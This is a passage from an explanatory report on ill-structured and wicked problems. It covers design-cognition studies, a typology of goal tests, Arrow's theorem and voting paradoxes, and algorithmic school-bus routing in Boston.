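On balance, the evidence favours the view that wickedness is a matter of degree along separate scales, with no sharp line between wicked problems and the rest. One scale is lack of structure in Simon's sense, and another is conflict over who should judge the result. The two can vary independently, as in the examples of chess and the town's road, so neither concept reduces to the other. The evidence is mostly arguments and examples, since nobody has measured a large set of problems on both scales and checked whether they cluster.

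Two scales may also be too few, because whether people can undo an attempt seems to be a separate matter from uncertainty and disagreement. However uncertain or divided its residents were, the town could ban lorries for a month, see what happened to the shops, and lift the ban, but it could not demolish 200 homes as a trial. Pérez-Ortiz treats the lack of any safe way to experiment as a result of uncertainty and disagreement combined, but Rittel and Webber were right to list whether an attempt can be undone separately.

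Pérez-Ortiz cites work by Levin and colleagues (2012) on "super-wicked" problems, such as climate change, which have four features beyond those of wicked problems: time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem are also causing it, no central authority is strong enough to act, and people irrationally put off acting. These are largely facts about whoever has to solve the problem. Simon had similarly thought that a problem's structure depended on the solver as well as the problem.

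### Wicked problems and machine learning

Pérez-Ortiz also compares the properties of wicked problems with the usual assumptions of machine learning. Researchers normally choose an objective in advance, train a system on past data, and test it on held-back data. This works if the objective stays fixed, the future resembles the past, and mistakes during training do little harm. In a wicked problem, people dispute the objective and cannot try out solutions safely.

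The system can also change what it is trying to predict. Suppose a program learns from last year's records where poachers are likely to strike, and sends rangers there. Some poachers move elsewhere. This year's records now depend partly on where the program sent the rangers, so if it is trained on them, it may learn more about the patrols than about the poachers.

A narrow test can mislead people even when they agree on the aim. If the aim is to cut emissions, for example, testing only how efficiently self-driving cars run on the road would miss the effects of manufacture and extra travel. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, because it drives more efficiently. But easier travel also leads people to travel more, and estimates of the increase in household driving range from 2% to 47%. Over their whole life cycle, including manufacture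 and extra use, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric cars with human drivers.

Pérez-Ortiz acknowledges that researchers already have partial remedies for some of these difficulties. Some methods keep learning as conditions change, and others search for plans that would work in many possible futures. For conflicting aims, a program can compute a Pareto frontier, the set of plans that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. With the original costs, the town's two routes would both be on the frontier, because one is cheaper and the other destroys fewer homes. A third route that cost $95 million and destroyed 20 homes would not be, because the route around the town is cheaper and destroys fewer homes. The program can discard the third route without being given a value for a home, but it can't choose between the other two.

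Leech and colleagues asked whether the hardest problems of AI are wicked. They considered ten problems that AI2050, a philanthropic programme, wants solved by the middle of the century. These include overcoming the technical limits of current AI, aligning its goals with human goals, and governing it well. They took "wicked" to mean unsolvable by nature, and argued that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked.

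Their case is strongest for technical progress, because people have accepted ways to tell whether a system can do something new. The proofs of 2026 support this, since a computer could check them. Leech and colleagues were more cautious about problems that involve human values, such as alignment and governance, which they called "better candidates" for wickedness. People judge solutions to such problems by how well the solutions fit their own values. For example, supporters of democracy and supporters of a surveillance state would count different inventions as progress in governing AI.

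They recommended separating the facts in a problem from the values. Problems that are largely about facts should then have near-optimal solutions, if people agree on a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is. This is sound advice for the factual part. But in the town, agreeing on the formula was the hard part, and Rittel and Webber would have said that the wicked part of a problem is making it precise. A democracy and a dictatorship could each write down its own precise version of the problem of governing AI and solve it.

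## Do people solve ill-structured problems differently from puzzles?

Simon expected ill-structured problems to require more knowledge than puzzles, but no new kind of mental process. This is partly a claim about people, so psychologists can test it, for example by comparing how people design a building with how they solve a puzzle. But almost twenty years after Simon's paper, Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, still knew of no empirical studies of the distinction.

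### Designers and puzzle solvers thinking aloud

Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli recorded twelve expert designers, each working alone for two to three hours and saying aloud whatever came to mind. Pirolli's *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992) gives the full account and analyses three of the recordings in detail. In these, an architect designed an automated post office for a site on the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed the machine to go inside it, and a professional writer of training courses planned lessons on how to use a word processor. An experimenter played the client and answered questions, but never started a conversation.

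For comparison, they took transcripts of students solving puzzles from a 1972 book by Newell and Simon. Two of the students had worked on this sum, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The last column adds 5 and 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column. That column adds L, L and 1, which is always odd, so R is odd. In the second column from the left, O plus E has to end in O, so E is either 0 or, with a carry, 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. The first column is then 5 + G + 1 = R, which makes R at least 7. Since R is odd and 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1. A few more steps give 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

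Goel and Pirolli listed twelve differences between puzzles and design problems. Several, such as the consequences of mistakes and the lack of right answers, also appear in Rittel and Webber. Goel and Pirolli emphasised the nature of the constraints. The rules of a puzzle define it. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing architecture. Designers cannot negotiate the laws of nature, but those laws leave most of a design open. In a footnote, they complained that Simon had failed, or refused, to recognise these distinctions.

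Their architect tried to negotiate the limits of the small triangular site the client had given him. He asked repeatedly whether he could go beyond it, because he wanted to replan the whole space between the surrounding buildings. The experimenter told him to keep to the triangle. If a student had asked to change a letter in DONALD, the researchers would have concluded that he couldn't do the puzzle.

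The researchers divided each transcript into statements and classified them. Statements in the designers' recordings averaged about eight seconds. Statements that "structure the problem" supply missing information about the starting point, the goal or the possible moves.

| | Designers | Puzzle solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that structure the problem | 24% on average (18% to 30%) | 0.3% |
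| Share of statements produced by explicit deduction | 1.3% | 41% |
| Parts into which one person divided the task | 34 (the architect) | 6 (one student) |
| Share of possible links between those parts that the person used | 7.4% | 20% |

The designers did most of their structuring early but returned to it throughout the session. They also built on earlier work more than the puzzle solvers did. The architect considered the outdoor seating six times. He kept the existing seats, then made them part of the building, then separated them from it, and finally moved them to the edges of the site and broke up their symmetry. One student also returned to the leftmost column of the sum six times, but his conclusions about G were mostly unconnected. He decided it was even, then 1 or 2, then 1 (correct), and finally 3.

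The designers' statements also show when they thought about the people who would use the design. This table combines the three designers.

| Share of statements | Structuring the problem | Preliminary design | Refinement | Detailed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About people | 22% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| About the purposes of the design | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| About the physical or internal structure of the design | 32% | 53% | 63% | 75% |
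| Drawn from the written brief or the experimenter | 46% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

Designers therefore seem to bring in information about people and their purposes mostly at the start, although 22% of the engineer's statements during refinement were about people. The table may also understate how much the later stages depend on knowledge of people. Nearly all the later statements drew on the designer's own memory, and an architect who has learned that people dislike queuing in the rain can put a roof over the machines without mentioning people.

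Some of the contrast with the puzzle solvers follows from the choice of tasks. Nobody needs to spend long structuring DONALD + GERALD, because the puzzle comes with its goal and rules. Goel and Pirolli chose extreme cases to make any differences easier to see. They also collected transcripts of people solving mathematics problems, which they regarded as an intermediate case, but left them out of this comparison. The designers were also experts who worked for hours, while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates who worked for at most 40 minutes, so some of the differences could come from experience or session length.

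But the gap between 24% and 0.3% is too large to dismiss, even with so few people. It supports Simon's own observation that people put much of their effort into formalizing problems, but it does not show that designers think by different means. Goel conceded that the two groups are hard to tell apart at the level of states and operators, the individual positions and moves that Simon's theory describes. The differences appeared only in larger patterns, such as the order of the phases and the links between parts.

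### An architect with brain damage

Goel later looked for evidence in the brain. In 2000 he and Jordan Grafman published a study of an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex, part of the region behind the forehead used for planning. They asked him to design a new layout for their laboratory, and gave the same task to an architect of similar age and education without such damage.

The patient understood the task and remarked that it was "a very simple problem". He still had his professional knowledge and used it skilfully while structuring the problem. But he could not move on to solving it, and he began his preliminary design only after two thirds of the session had passed.

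Goel's explanation is that early design requires vague and ambiguous ideas, which the right prefrontal cortex tolerates better than the left, and that the left is better suited to precise ideas. *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, York University's description of his research programme, calls the early phase "cognitive groping" and the data from the 2000 study preliminary.

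This patient knew enough about architecture but could not design the laboratory, and a single such case can refute the general claim that knowledge is sufficient. Simon's suggestion that ill-structured problems might differ only in the amount of knowledge they require therefore needs at least some qualification. Simon could reply that the damage had affected the mechanism that retrieves knowledge at the right moment, which was also part of his theory.

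One patient cannot show much about where in the brain this ability lies, because others with similar damage might design well, and this man might have been slow to start designing before his injury. Comparing two architects on one design task also doesn't show that design and puzzles depend on different parts of the brain. To show that, researchers would want some patients who can solve puzzles but not design, and others with the reverse pattern.

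### Are the same people good at both?

In *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*, Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995) predicted and found that people's performance on well-defined problems was independent of their performance on ill-defined ones. They defined a well-defined problem as one with a single, guaranteed solution, and an ill-defined problem as one with several solutions, none of them guaranteed. If both kinds required the same processes, one might expect people who are good at one to be good at the other.

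They also asked participants about their epistemic beliefs, or assumptions about what knowledge is and how people acquire it. These beliefs were related to performance on the ill-defined problems but not on the well-defined ones. Schraw and his colleagues concluded that the two kinds of problem require separate cognitive processes.

That conclusion goes further than the result. Two sets of scores can look unrelated because one of the tests is unreliable, and solutions to ill-defined problems are hard to score reliably. The usual formula is

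observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the two skills have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, where 1 means that scores contain no luck. The researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.29. In a group of forty people, a correlation of that size would often not be statistically significant.

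Even a true correlation of zero would be compatible with Simon's theory. He thought performance depends heavily on what the solver knows, and a person can know a lot about algebra and little about housing policy. The same processes would then produce good answers in one subject and poor answers in the other. Beliefs about knowledge could also affect performance without any difference in process. Someone who believes every question has one right answer may stop at the first plausible plan for a park, but the same belief does no harm when they are adding a column of figures.

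In *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, Namsoo Hong (1998) found more overlap between the two kinds of problem solving. Knowledge of the subject and the ability to justify an answer were important for both. Solving ill-structured problems also required metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and some non-cognitive factors. This suggests that ill-structured problems require additional abilities rather than an entirely separate set. The finding fits Simon's theory fairly well, since a solver with incomplete goals has more to keep track of.

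### When the problem changes with the solution

Simon's architect adds requirements as the house takes shape. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) studied whether designers also revise their idea of the problem itself. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud and could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials, costs and passengers.

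One of them, designer 3, considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then remembered that the train's toilets were already a kind of disposal system, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He decided to change that too, and began to design a container that would suck in the litter and compress it. After some sketching, he asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway.

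Designer 4 first expanded the task when he noticed that a "system" had to include getting the litter off the train. Later he narrowed it because he was running out of time, keeping the existing method of emptying the bins and giving up on building a bin into the seat.

The clearest case concerned newspapers. The designers read in different places on the sheets that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers left them on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was considering recycling. All nine put these facts together and decided to collect newspapers separately. This simplified the problem and suggested a solution, such as a rack attached to the bin. They then reconsidered the problem with this solution in mind and changed their earlier ideas to fit. Dorst and Cross call this back-and-forth "co-evolution", a term they took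 from a model by Maher and two colleagues.

All nine designers thought the newspaper idea was original, but 21 students had also thought of it in an earlier study with the same assignment. So people can arrive at the same idea very predictably even when nobody has fully specified the problem. Simon's theory can explain this, because a mechanism that recognises familiar patterns would tend to find the same pattern in the same set of sheets.

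Later research also found co-evolution outside the laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that it occurred regularly in a study of team-based design practice and that the team leader often started it.

Dorst and Cross did not compare the designers with people solving puzzles, who also sometimes see a problem in a new way. Someone who thinks of the colours of the squares in the domino puzzle has changed how they represent it. But the task is still to cover the same 62 squares, whereas designer 3 gave himself a different task. He could do this because the brief was open enough to allow it, and he still thought he needed the railway's opinion.

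Experienced designers also differ widely. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, reclassified the same nine recordings by activity. Designer 9 spent 39% of his statements on gathering information and 16% on generating solutions. For designer 8, the figures were 4% and 39%. Structuring made up between 24% and 72% of a designer's statements, if it includes gathering and assessing information, identifying constraints and defining the problem. Goel and Pirolli's range of 18% to 30%, from three designers, was therefore probably too narrow, although the two studies' categories don't match exactly. The variation also makes the late start of Goel and Grafman's patient harder to interpret, because they compared him with only one healthy architect.

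Five design teachers scored the nine designers' concepts out of ten. Designer 8's concept got 6.8 for creativity but only 3.4 overall, the lowest overall score. Kruger and Cross found that designers who concentrated on generating solutions tended to score higher for creativity and lower for overall quality, while those who concentrated on the problem tended to achieve the best balance of the two. Each of these groups had only three designers, so one unusual person could account for much of the difference.

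### One kind of process or two?

Together these studies give good evidence that people spend their effort differently on ill-structured problems and puzzles. Designers ask more questions, change the task, use less explicit deduction and develop their early ideas instead of abandoning them. It does not follow that a machine would need a new kind of process to do the same. The same human mind produces very different behavior on different tasks, such as cooking dinner and filling in a tax form.

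Goel and Pirolli likewise assumed that people use the same problem-solving system for every task, and attributed the differences they found to the tasks. Their results therefore can't show that people have two kinds of problem-solving process.

Pirolli and Daniel Berger tested Simon's claim more directly by writing a program in Soar, a system descended from Simon and Newell's GPS. Soar applies rules in repeated cycles. When the rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an "impasse" and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. For example, if it has no rule for writing a course plan, it starts on the smaller problem of working out what the plan should contain.

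The program simulated one professional designer, who had three hours to plan six lessons for secretaries at a fictional umbrella company. Pirolli and Berger wanted it to produce the same notes he had made, in the same order. It used about 300 rules and finished in 1,050 cycles. At roughly ten seconds of human thought per cycle, that comes to 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours. The ten-second figure was only an order-of-magnitude assumption, so the close match with the designer's three hours is less impressive than it looks.

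The simulation supports Simon to the extent that a program built from the older mechanisms could carry out a design task. But Pirolli and Berger already had a recording of the designer at work when they wrote the program, and they supplied the knowledge he had used, so it may not be able to produce a different design. Its success also does not show that people use the same mechanisms, because two quite different processes can produce the same notes.

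Goel's experiment on sketching suggests that the older mechanisms might lack a way to use ambiguity. He restricted industrial and graphic designers to either freehand sketches or precise, technical-style diagrams during part of their work. With sketches, they produced more alternatives and more often saw a new meaning in what they had drawn. Someone might draw a light bulb, for example, recognise it as a human head, and get a new idea. GPS could not have reinterpreted its logical expressions in this way, since each symbol had one fixed meaning. Simon might have answered that seeing a head in a light bulb is an act of recognition, which his theory already included. The experiment shows that ambiguity is useful to designers, but not whether handling it takes a new kind of process or a better version of an old one.

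AI systems now provide another kind of evidence. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof and also completed most of the incompletely specified freelance jobs in SWE-Clar. One trained model can therefore solve both well-structured and ill-structured problems. This doesn't prove Simon right that both rely on the same processes, because training could have produced different processes for each within the model.

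## Which kinds of missing structure call for human judgment?

Whatever mental processes people use, a solver has to get a problem's missing structure from somewhere. An architect can look up the coldest winter temperature in a handbook, but only the client can say whether she would give up a bedroom for a better view. So whether a problem calls for human judgment depends on why its structure is missing. There are at least four possible reasons:

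- The relevant knowledge is vast, as Simon emphasised.
- The solver doesn't know the laws of nature involved, or knows them only roughly, like the robot whose wheels slip on the kitchen tiles.
- The aims are unsettled, as when a client asks for "a comfortable house".
- People dispute who has the right to decide, as they did over the freeways.

This list and the five kinds of goal test below are this report's own synthesis of work by Simon, Rittel and Webber, and later writers, none of whom proposed them in this form.

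Vast knowledge and unknown laws make an answer harder to find without making its success a matter of opinion. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer was looking for a rule behind the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. The rule could have taken any mathematical form, and nobody knew enough physics to narrow it down. Balmer found that the four visible wavelengths, in billionths of a metre, fit the formula

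364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6, this gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1. With n equal to 7 it gives 397.0, and hydrogen does emit light at that wavelength. Nobody could explain the formula until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, but measurements could test it from the start. Balmer's problem was ill structured, but whether the formula was right didn't depend on his opinion of it.

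Policy researchers separate facts from aims in a similar way. Hoppe's *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (2018) uses much the same two scales as the grid of AI examples, which was adapted from his earlier work. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary of a paper by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco, separates how complex a system is from how much its stakeholders diverge.

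Stakeholder divergence is too broad a category for deciding when a task needs human judgment, because it includes differences in knowledge as well as in values and power. Two doctors who disagree about how a virus spreads may both accept the results of a good study, but that study won't settle a disagreement about how much freedom people should give up to slow the virus.

### Five kinds of goal test

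Suppose that X is the set of possible answers to a task and g is its goal test. For any answer x in X, g(x) says whether x passes, or how good it is. In the factoring contest, X contains pairs of whole numbers greater than 1, and a pair passes if its product is 8051. Tasks differ in how anyone can find out the value of g(x):

1. In a computed test, someone has stated g, and a machine can work out g(x) by calculation or measurement, without people.
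2. In a preset test, g contains a number or rule that people have to choose. Once they have chosen it, a machine can work out g(x) for every x.
3. In a verdict test, g(x) is what a particular person says about x. The person would say the same about x at any time, but nobody has a formula for it.
4. In a shifting verdict, what the person says about x also depends on which other proposals they have seen.
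5. With conflicting verdicts, several people each have their own g, and they accept no rule for combining them.

A problem that is hard only because the relevant knowledge is vast or the laws are unknown can still have a computed test. When the aims are unsettled, the problem has a preset test, a verdict test or a shifting verdict, depending on how far people can settle the aims in advance. When people dispute who has the right to decide, the result is conflicting verdicts.

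A criterion that people chose in advance can easily be mistaken for one that a model computed. ANZSOG gives organising hospital resources for COVID-19 patients as an example of a problem with a complex system but little disagreement. Suppose a model compares two ways of assigning intensive care beds. One would save 100 patients who would live another 10 years on average, and the other would save 80 patients who would live another 20. The first plan saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (1,600 against 1,000). The hospital has to choose between these measures before the model can rank the plans.

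People may also need to revisit such a choice after handing it to a machine. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that using an AI system changes the situation its designers had in mind, so its designers need to keep hearing from the people it affects, including those who object. Doctors who see the first week's results might change their minds about counting years of life. The test would then be preset for only a week at a time, and the hospital would have to review it regularly.

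### A client who changes her mind

Suppose an architect shows a client plan A, a compact three-bedroom house, and the client gives it 8 out of 10. A week later she sees plan B, which has a window seat on the stairs overlooking the garden, and gives it a 9. When she looks at plan A again, she gives it a 5 because it has nowhere to sit and look out.

She has not made a mistake or contradicted herself. But a program that stored her first score would still rate plan A at 8 and might go on to produce more compact houses without window seats. In symbols, the test has changed from g(x) to g(x, h), where h is the history of proposals she has seen.

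One could object that her wishes never changed. She may always have wanted somewhere to sit by a window, and plan B only helped her notice. If so, this is an ordinary verdict test, and her first score was an unreliable report of her verdict.

Dobbe and his colleagues distinguish "normative uncertainty", where a standard exists and a system has to learn it, from "normative indeterminacy", where there is no prior standard or agreement to learn. They compare this to a puzzle about vagueness, which asks how many grains someone must remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that there is an exact number that nobody knows. Others hold that people could know everything about the sand and still have no reason to prefer one cut-off to another, and still others that each community draws the line for itself.

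Dobbe and colleagues liken epistemicism to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for AI safety, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns it from their behaviour. More observation helps if people already have the preference, but it helps less if they are still forming it.

In principle, an experiment could distinguish the two cases. Researchers could show many similar clients the same plans in different orders. If the order didn't affect which plan they ended up preferring, it would be reasonable to say they had a fixed preference to discover. If it did, no single g would describe what those clients wanted before they saw the plans. An architect could then raise a plan's score by choosing what to show before it, without improving the plan.

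### Three residents and three routes

Conflicting verdicts are a different difficulty, because they can arise even when everyone knows exactly what they want. Suppose the town's engineers have found a third route for the road, across a farm.

| Route | Cost | Homes lost | Trees felled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the town | $60 million | 200 | 300 |
| Through the wood | $90 million | 10 | 4,000 |
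| Across the farm | $110 million | 25 | 50 |

Three residents will vote, each ranking the routes from best to worst. A taxpayer who wants the lowest cost ranks them town, wood, farm. A householder who wants to save as many homes as possible ranks them wood, farm, town. A naturalist who wants to save trees ranks them farm, town, wood.

These rankings follow the same pattern as those of the three park plans, so majority votes between pairs of routes produce a cycle. The town beats the wood, the wood beats the farm, and the farm beats the town.

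The council could hold just two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining route, but then the order would decide the result. If the first vote is between the town and the wood, the town wins and then loses to the farm. If it is between the wood and the farm, the wood wins and then loses to the town. If it is between the farm and the town, the farm wins and then loses to the wood. The route that enters last always wins, so any of the three residents could get their favourite by choosing the order of the votes.

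The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. It raises the question of whether a better voting rule could avoid it.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. Instead of examining voting rules one by one, he listed conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five, which for the road come to this:

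- The rule works however the residents happen to rank the routes.
- It always puts the routes in order from best to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- If every resident prefers one route to another, the group's ranking does too.
- No resident is a "dictator", whose preference for one route over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.
- The group's ranking of any two routes depends only on how the residents rank those two.

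Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Another method, the Borda count, gives points for each place in a resident's ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every route in the example gets six points. Unlike a cycle, this three-way tie is an ordering, but it doesn't help the council choose a route.

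The Borda count breaks a different condition, that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. The encyclopedia gives an example with three voters and four candidates, in which candidate B beats candidate A by 11 points to 10. One voter, who prefers A to B, then moves B from second place to last. B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better. A voter could do this dishonestly to help A, and Borda is said to have replied indignantly to this objection that his method was for honest people.

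### What the theorem assumes

Arrow required the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but majority voting may work well if the residents' preferences follow a common pattern. Suppose each resident cares only about the road's distance from the town centre, and likes a route less the further it is from their ideal distance. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting on such preferences always gives an ordering if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, whose ideal distance lies in the middle.

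This result does not apply to the three residents because the routes differ in cost, homes and trees, and each resident cares about something different. Discussion might bring them closer to a common pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect, which gives some support to Rittel's hope that explaining judgments would make agreement more likely. Even residents who still preferred different routes could come to agree on which issue divided them.

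The theorem also limits the rule to rankings. A ranking doesn't show whether the householder considers the town route a disaster or only slightly worse than the farm route. The council could instead ask residents to grade each route, then compare each route's median grade.

| | Through the town | Through the wood | Across the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| Householder | Terrible | Excellent | Good |
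| Naturalist | Poor | Terrible | Good |
| Middle grade | Poor | Acceptable | Good |

These grades agree with the residents' original rankings, but now there is no cycle and the farm wins. Comparing middle grades meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had not covered this possibility.

But the method works only if the residents mean roughly the same thing by "poor" and "terrible". If each resident can set the thresholds anywhere, the grades contain no more usable information than the rankings did, and a result similar to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen similarly found that numerical measures of how strongly people feel help only if someone can compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. The council would have to say how much the naturalist's loss of 4,000 trees matters compared with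 the householder's loss of her neighbours.

Arrow also assumed that each person can compare any two options and judge one better or both equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Dobbe and his colleagues use, argues that some options are "on a par". They are about as important as each other but so different in kind that they are not equal, and neither is better. Suppose that a resident can't choose between saving a neighbourhood and saving a wood. If the two were equal for her, making one route $1,000 cheaper should decide it. If she still can't choose, they aren't equal for her, and she has no ranking to give the council.

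So the theorem still allows the town to reach a decision. Councils use voting rules all the time, and residents who agree on a rule beforehand can use it to combine their verdicts. But someone has to choose the rule, and residents who dislike the result can object to a condition the rule breaks or a comparison it relies on. The dispute doesn't depend on the theorem, either. With only two routes, majority voting can't produce a cycle, but, as Rittel pointed out, the claim that the majority should get its way is still a judgment about values.

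The theorem might seem to threaten the claim that experiments can test a scientific law. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied it to the choice between scientific theories, with criteria in place of voters. Scientists want a theory that fits the data, is simple and covers a wide range of cases, and ranking three theories by these criteria can produce the same inconsistency as the three residents' rankings of the routes. Other philosophers have questioned whether Arrow's conditions suit the choice of a theory. For example, a resident might have ranked the routes differently, but it is hard to see how the same theories could have had a different order of simplicity.

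Okasha's argument shows that measurements may not be enough to choose a theory, as with the ecologist who had to decide how much weight to give simplicity in a theory of her lake. But a narrower task, such as predicting the next wavelength of hydrogen, still has a test that can be computed. If a rival to Balmer's formula had fitted the first four lines perfectly but predicted 450 nanometres for the fifth, it would have been wrong, however simple it was.

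### Definite tests that concern people

A task with a definite test can still require a good deal of knowledge about people. A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will get 52% of the vote is three points off if the official count is 49%. The voters produced that result, but they didn't judge the forecast. A good forecast requires knowing who is likely to vote and whether people tell pollsters the truth.

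In poker, the chips determine who has won. Suppose the pot is $100, and on the last round of betting a player's only remaining opponent bets $50. The player's hand can beat only a bluff. She can pay $50 for a chance to win $150, so calling breaks even if the opponent is bluffing a quarter of the time. If he bluffs 40% of the time in this situation, calling gains an average of 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = $30. If he bluffs 10% of the time, it loses an average of $30.

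When two poker players take turns dealing, there is a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, and a computer can search for it using only the rules of the game, with no knowledge of people. But this strategy does not take full advantage of an opponent who bluffs too often. To win as much as possible from a particular person, a player has to learn that person's habits.

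The next table separates the kind of test from the subject matter.

| | Subject matter not about people | Subject matter about people |
|---|---|---|
| Definite test | Factoring 8051; predicting hydrogen's wavelengths | Forecasting an election; winning as much as possible from a poker opponent |
| No definite test | Choosing the most elegant proof of a theorem; arranging flowers | Writing a eulogy; setting a tax rate |

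Mathematicians decide whether a proof is elegant, even when the proof is entirely about numbers. A solver that knows nothing about people therefore has the facts it needs for the proof in the table, but no test of whether the result is elegant. The election is different because the solver has a test and lacks the facts it needs to do well.

Mitrovic and Weerasinghe, who build programs that coach students through problems (intelligent tutoring systems, or ITSs), also distinguished ill-defined subjects from ill-defined tasks in *Revisiting Ill-Definedness and the Consequences for ITSs*. They had noticed that other researchers often treated the two as the same. The standard notation for designing databases, for example, is well defined, with few components and exact rules. But a student who has to turn a company's vague requirements into a design has no procedure to follow and no simple way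 to check the result. In essay writing, both the subject and the task are ill defined.

Mitrovic and Weerasinghe believed that an ill-defined subject could not contain a well-defined task. Election forecasting looks like a counterexample, since political scientists have no complete theory of how people vote but anyone can compare a forecast with the count. Mitrovic and Weerasinghe could reply that they also consider whether a task has a clear starting point and a known procedure, and forecasting has no procedure that guarantees the right answer. That is a fair defence of their classification, but it also shows why "ill defined" is too coarse a label for deciding whether a task needs human judgment, since a task without a procedure can still have a good test for its answers.

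### Sorting some tasks

Here are ten tasks with the kind of test that each one most naturally has.

| Task | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Computed | A proof checker can verify each step. |
| Finding a formula that predicts a new measurement | Computed | An instrument gives the value to compare with the prediction. |
| Forecasting a candidate's share of the vote | Computed | The official count gives the answer, though making the forecast takes knowledge of people. |
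| Choosing the cheapest furnace that will keep a house comfortable | Preset | Once someone has set the temperature, the rest is arithmetic. |
| Timetabling a school's exams | Preset | The school decides how many exams a day are too many, and a program counts the violations. |
| Choosing a ripe melon for a friend who likes them very sweet | Verdict | Her taste is steady, but only she can say whether this one is sweet enough. |
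| Composing a fugue | Shifting verdict | What the composer has already written leads him to add requirements. |
| Designing a house for a client | Shifting verdict | Each plan can change what she wants from the next. |
| Choosing a road through a divided town | Conflicting verdicts | The residents rank the routes differently and accept no common rule. |
| Setting a tax rate | Conflicting verdicts | People disagree about how to weigh one household's loss against another's gain. |

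Some of these placements are debatable. If the friend cares only about sweetness, for example, a few tastings could show how much sugar she likes, and a preset test using an instrument that measures sugar could then replace her verdict.

Large tasks usually contain parts with different kinds of test. Designing the house includes choosing a furnace, and setting a tax includes estimating how much money it would raise, which economists can do. A government could replace the whole question with a narrower one, such as finding the lowest income tax rate that would raise $2 billion. That task has a preset test, but people who think the rich should pay a higher rate would say the government had left out the question they cared about.

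An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows why a survey of what people want would not settle that question. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor. If the government takes some of Peter's money and gives it to Paul, Paul approves and Peter objects. If their fortunes were swapped, the same transfer would take from a poor man to give to a rich one, but Paul would still approve and Peter would still object. A rule based only on who prefers what has to treat the two transfers alike, though most people think they are very different. To distinguish them, the rule would need to specify how much one man's poverty matters, and the people who pay the tax disagree about that too.

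## What happens when human judgment is written down as a test?

Even when people disagree about a task's aims, somebody may write them down in a form a computer can check, because the computer can then compare far more options than a committee could. Boston's public schools did this twice in 2017, first for bus routes and then for school start times. The district used the new routes but withdrew the new start times within weeks. AI developers now do something similar when training language models on open-ended work such as answering medical questions. They start from a written list of criteria for a good answer, and a second model checks whether each answer meets them.

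### Routing Boston's school buses

In 2016 Boston spent $120 million on taking nearly 30,000 students to school, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. Staff worked out the routes by hand. The district held a contest for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain how their program builds the routes:

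1. It assigns each student to a bus stop within an acceptable walk of home.
2. For each school, it links the stops into trips, so that no bus is too full and no child rides for too long.
3. It links trips to different schools into a morning's work for each bus.

The best trips for one school may be bad for the city. Suppose a school could use either three long trips or four short ones. Three trips take fewer buses, but a bus that finishes a long trip may be too late to start another school's trip. The program therefore prepares several sets of trips for each school, then chooses among them for all the schools together. On artificial test cases, preparing two sets per school instead of one improved the results by 20%.

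The staff's routes needed 650 buses and the program's needed 530. To make the transition smoother, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Routing has a preset test because the program could check any set of routes once people had decided how far a child may walk and how long a child may ride.

### A formula for start times

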